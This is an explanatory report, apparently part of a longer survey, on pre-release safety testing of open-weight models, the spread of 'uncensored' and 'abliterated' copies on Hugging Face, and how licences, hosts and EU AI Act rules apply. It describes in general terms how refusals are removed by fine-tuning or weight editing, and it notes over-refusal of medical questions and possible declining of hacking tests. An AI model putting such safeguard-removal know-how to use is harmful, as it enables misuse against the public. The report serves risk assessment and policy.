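In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since taken a similar approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input could make harmful abilities easier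 to use, a risk that OpenAI's comparison of scores did not cover.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is much less informative than OpenAI's. It reports tests of versions with suppressed refusals but gives no scores, so readers can't compare those versions with experts or other models. It states only that data processing "may include" filtering to remove poor-quality data "or to advance safety or other objectives", and doesn't name any dangerous subject that was filtered out. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in a separate document about the company's training data. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company lists whether filtering reduces dangerous capabilities as one of the questions it wants researchers to answer.

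Meta left out malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for programming. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the assessment assumed an attacker who isn't an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, since a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has already altered. Meta says it plans to explore such fine-tuning in future.

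Meta decided to release the model because it did no better overall than three open models, including gpt-oss-120b. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, for example, it solved 25%, while the others solved between 17.5% and 27.5%. Meta's baseline therefore included a model that OpenAI had released partly because it added little to existing open models.

Meta also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on a challenge instead of attempting it, which may have lowered its score. OpenAI had reported no refusals in its own hacking tests, so either the model behaved differently there or OpenAI didn't count such answers as refusals. Testing a copy trained to comply would have helped show whether gpt-oss was declining these challenges or couldn't solve them.

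The developers of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 remove its refusals before testing it for malicious use, including help with weapons and disinformation. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they test the altered copies and the release candidates in five languages, and give a cybersecurity company and two Swiss government bodies early access. Removing refusals shows what the model can already do, but not what it could learn from further training. This limitation mattered little for gpt-oss in biology, where most of the gain came from compliance and browsing, but it could matter more for a model with large gaps in its knowledge.

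Developers released many other open-weight models in 2026, so these examples don't show how common such testing has become. The testing depends heavily on the attacker the developer imagines. OpenAI assumed an expert with at least a million dollars, while Meta assumed someone who couldn't fine-tune a model at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should describe potential attackers in more detail, and finds that published assessments often don't explain their methods clearly.

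### What a fuller evaluation would require

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, evaluation, staged release and the tracking of models after release. They want developers to test many more kinds of changes than fine-tuning, because compressing a model, merging it with another or altering its internal states can also weaken its safeguards. Nobody yet knows which of these tests are necessary and which are redundant, and running every combination would take too much computing.

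They also warn that without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that improve a score without making misuse harder. OpenAI's approach largely avoids this problem for refusals, since it removes them before measuring capability. It is less thorough on filtering, because OpenAI didn't try to teach the model what the filter had removed. A fuller test would try to teach the model this material with several budgets and report the cost and result of each. It would also compare filtered and unfiltered models on realistic tasks with web access. Casper and colleagues know of no such comparison in large models, although human experts search their own subject better than non-experts do.

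Even a thorough test can miss uses that nobody thought of. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend widening access in stages, so that a developer can watch how people use a model before an irreversible release. Thinking Machines also supports this and suggests monitored access, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and early access for vetted defenders. It acknowledges that each stage gives more people a chance to misuse the model.

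More technical forms of partial release are further from being practical. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own server and give users the rest, but constant communication between the two parts would slow the model down, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion.

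## Altered copies in circulation, and what licences, hosts and law add

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed that other people would remove the model's refusals. People have done this to thousands of open-weight models and posted the results online, so anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one instead of fine-tuning their own. After release, a developer can still rely on licence terms, hosting sites' policies and the law. These have some effect on companies and public uploads, but very little on someone who runs a saved copy at home.

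### Counting altered models

Most altered models are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels signalling removed safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. One common label is "uncensored". Another, "abliterated", means that someone edited the weights to suppress refusals without retraining the model. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

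Researchers' totals are higher, mainly because they searched more widely. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for telltale words and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. His search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't imply that anyone removed a safeguard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced which models people had built from which others, and on what data. Starting from 1,218 known examples, they identified 11,598 uncensored models. The latest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is 12,360 repositories for January 2024 to early March 2026.

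Many of these repositories hold copies of the same models. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed versions that run more easily on home computers. The rest were merged models and datasets. The total of 12,360 is therefore more than three times the number of separate attempts to remove safeguards.

New altered models are also appearing faster. Until late 2025, people posted about 89 originals a month. The rate rose to about 338 over the next four and a half months, after the release of a tool that automates the process. People used the tool to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period, they posted about 155 a month made by other methods, so the tool accounts for only part of the growth.

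### What labels and downloads show

The labels are a fairly good guide to whether a model refuses. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had identified, which answered 69% without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 models they had classed as censored.

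A model may comply with a request without being able to help much. The most common size in the 10a Labs collection is 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best open-weight models. It's also impossible to tell from a model's label alone what its developer wanted. The second most "liked" model on Lin and colleagues' list is R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove political censorship.

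Download counts can be even more misleading. The models on that list averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded account for nearly half of that total, but seven of them are developers' original releases rather than altered copies, and those seven alone make up about 40% of all downloads. The most downloaded model, with almost 20 million, is a base model that never had refusal training. Lin and colleagues include such models because they define "uncensored" as lacking safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them.

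Download counts can also overstate or understate the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session may download the same model every time, so 200 sessions would look like 200 people. But one download can supply an application with thousands of users, and Hugging Face can't count copies that people share elsewhere.

### Evidence of use and harm

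Software built on altered models is better evidence of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 code projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. An AI model did the classification, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models and 32 related listings on three underground forums. They treat sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, alongside hacking and malicious code. This sexual content ranges from legal erotica to sexual material about children, so we can't tell from their totals how much of the activity is criminal.

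These counts don't measure how many crimes the models have made possible, and evidence of serious harm is mostly anecdotal because nobody can observe what people ask a model on their own computers. NPR reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether the person could have found them elsewhere.

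The risk could grow without any increase in the number of altered models, because the models are improving. Stokel-Walker describes a test, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which a recent open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone.

### Why people want models without safeguards

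Refusals can hinder security researchers, who need models that will examine flaws and write attack code, and police, who may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Lin and colleagues also found 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy. A cautious model may refuse to answer an ordinary patient's questions on these subjects.

Privacy is another reason. Someone who runs a model at home can ask about an illness or a legal problem without a company keeping a record. A developer can't offer that privacy without also hiding misuse.

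Some people object on principle to a few companies deciding what everyone's models may discuss. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". R1 1776 gives that argument some support, since the DeepSeek restrictions it removed served a government's interests rather than users' safety. The argument is weaker for removing every refusal, including those about weapons or child abuse.

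Critics worry most about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made copies to everyone creates an obvious further risk. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, is concerned about the tone of some altered models as well as the information they provide. In demonstrations, these models responded to talk of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further.

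Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt torn. He wants research into ways of customising a model without removing all its safeguards, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. A security company could then have a model that discusses malware but still refuses to help with a bomb. This would suit many legitimate users, but it wouldn't stop others from removing the remaining safeguards.

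### Stable Diffusion 2

Users can also pressure a developer over what it filters in its next release. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into pictures. For version 2, released that November, it filtered adult images out of the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce.

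Many users objected. One complained on the model's main discussion channel that the company was abandoning its original values for "censorship", Artnet News reported. According to The Decoder, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic had explained why a developer should publish a model containing both sexual images and images of children. He added that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, so he evidently didn't expect the filter to stop people who wanted such pictures. Anyone who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1, whose weights were already public.

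Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) said the original filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company added, "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters."

The filter estimates how likely each image is to be unsafe and removes those above a cut-off. According to Stability AI's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the company trained the finished version 2 for another 55,000 steps with the old cut-off of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98. The old cut-off would remove a beach photograph rated 30% likely to be unsafe, while the new one would keep it, along with an image rated 95%. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content, but that depends on the detector scoring nearly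 all such images above 0.98.

The strict filters in the Deep Ignorance study also removed a lot of harmless material. Few users would notice the loss of some technical biology, but many want pictures of people. A developer is probably more likely to keep a strict filter if the harmless material it removes is something most customers never ask for.

### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model altered to remove its refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the policy leaves the status of most altered models unclear.

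Stokel-Walker found that the site applied the policy unevenly. In early October 2026, it took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other models by the same creator with labels such as "unrestricted", and models that other people promoted for cyberattacks. The company didn't respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

Earlier evidence also suggests that moderation is light. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models on their list as unsuitable for some audiences. This is an imperfect measure of enforcement because the list includes ordinary base models that the site had little reason to flag. Hugging Face generally acts on reports from users, so a developer that finds an altered copy of its model may have to report it.

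When a host takes down a model's page, copies of the model often remain online elsewhere. The originals in the 10a Labs collection had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually under other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

Hosts have some influence because a few accounts make many of the copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, while at least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Acting against those three would affect far more files than pursuing most of the original authors. But one of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, and closing it would hurt many users who had no interest in removing safeguards. Another disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but according to the company, copies of the account's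 936 files remained in circulation.

### What a licence can forbid

A licence lets a developer set conditions on using, changing and sharing its model. It works best against an identifiable business with something to lose. Lin and colleagues traced 98 open models behind web applications and found that at least a quarter were being used in breach of their licence terms. A developer can't enforce terms against people it can't identify. Sokhansanj notes that third parties often repost models without the login the developer required. The developer may then not know who has a copy.

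The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason not to restrict modification too tightly. It requires a company that releases a general-purpose model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Developers are exempt from these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, which must allow modification, unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk".

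A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, if these are proportionate and don't discriminate. A developer could therefore probably forbid the use of its model for weapons and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it banned all fine-tuning.

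### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", usually the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another organisation's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission says in its guidelines that they do so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

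If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

For most models, even a modifier who crosses the threshold needs to document only their own changes and the data they used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

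Someone who fine-tunes a model on 0.05% as many tokens as its developer used in pretraining, close to the amount in the Deep Ignorance attack, would be nowhere near the threshold. For a model with *N* parameters, pretrained on *D* tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token gives a ratio of

$$\frac{6N \times 0.0005D}{6ND} = 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

The threshold is 33.3%, so the run would have to be about 667 times as long to reach it. If pretraining used 550 billion tokens, the modifier could train on about 183 billion before crossing the threshold, while this run uses 275 million.

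This assumes that the modifier updates the whole model, that each token takes the same computation in both stages, and that the token count includes every repeated pass through the data. It also counts only pretraining as the original computation, so the modifier's share would be even smaller if the developer did a lot of training afterwards. Generating private training data can add to the total for a model with systemic risk, but it would have to add several hundred times the computation of the run.

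The substitute thresholds don't change the conclusion. The table applies both rules to two invented models, the larger of which poses systemic risk.

| Original training | 0.05% run | Threshold if original is known | Threshold if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.5 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In the closest case, the smaller model whose original figure is unknown, the run is still 67 times too small. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a wiki-trained model, and restoring it took about 2.5% of pretraining, which would still be 13 times too small. Abliteration involves no training, so it counts for almost nothing by this measure.

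The Commission set the threshold as a share of the computation used to train the original model, so that the rule would apply equally to small and large models. It expects a modification that uses that much computation to change a model significantly, and accepts that few current modifications reach the threshold. But computation is a poor measure of changes to safeguards, because removing a capable model's refusals can take almost no computation and still make the model much more dangerous.

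The Commission's guidelines leave some room to treat such a case differently. They describe the one-third figure as indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing all of a powerful model's safeguards meets that test. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a narrower reading, in which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

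Many people who post altered models might fall outside these rules. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free ones, so a hobbyist's upload may not count. Someone who only runs an altered model at home hasn't placed it on the market. Other laws, including those against fraud and hacking, still apply to what people do with altered models.

The original developer keeps its own duties, which for a model with systemic risk include assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. One reason the Commission gives for making large-scale modifiers responsible is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee what they will do. By the same reasoning, the Commission could expect a developer to foresee small and common changes, such as the removal of refusals, and to test for them before release.

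The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to recall a model from the market. A recall wouldn't remove copies people have saved.
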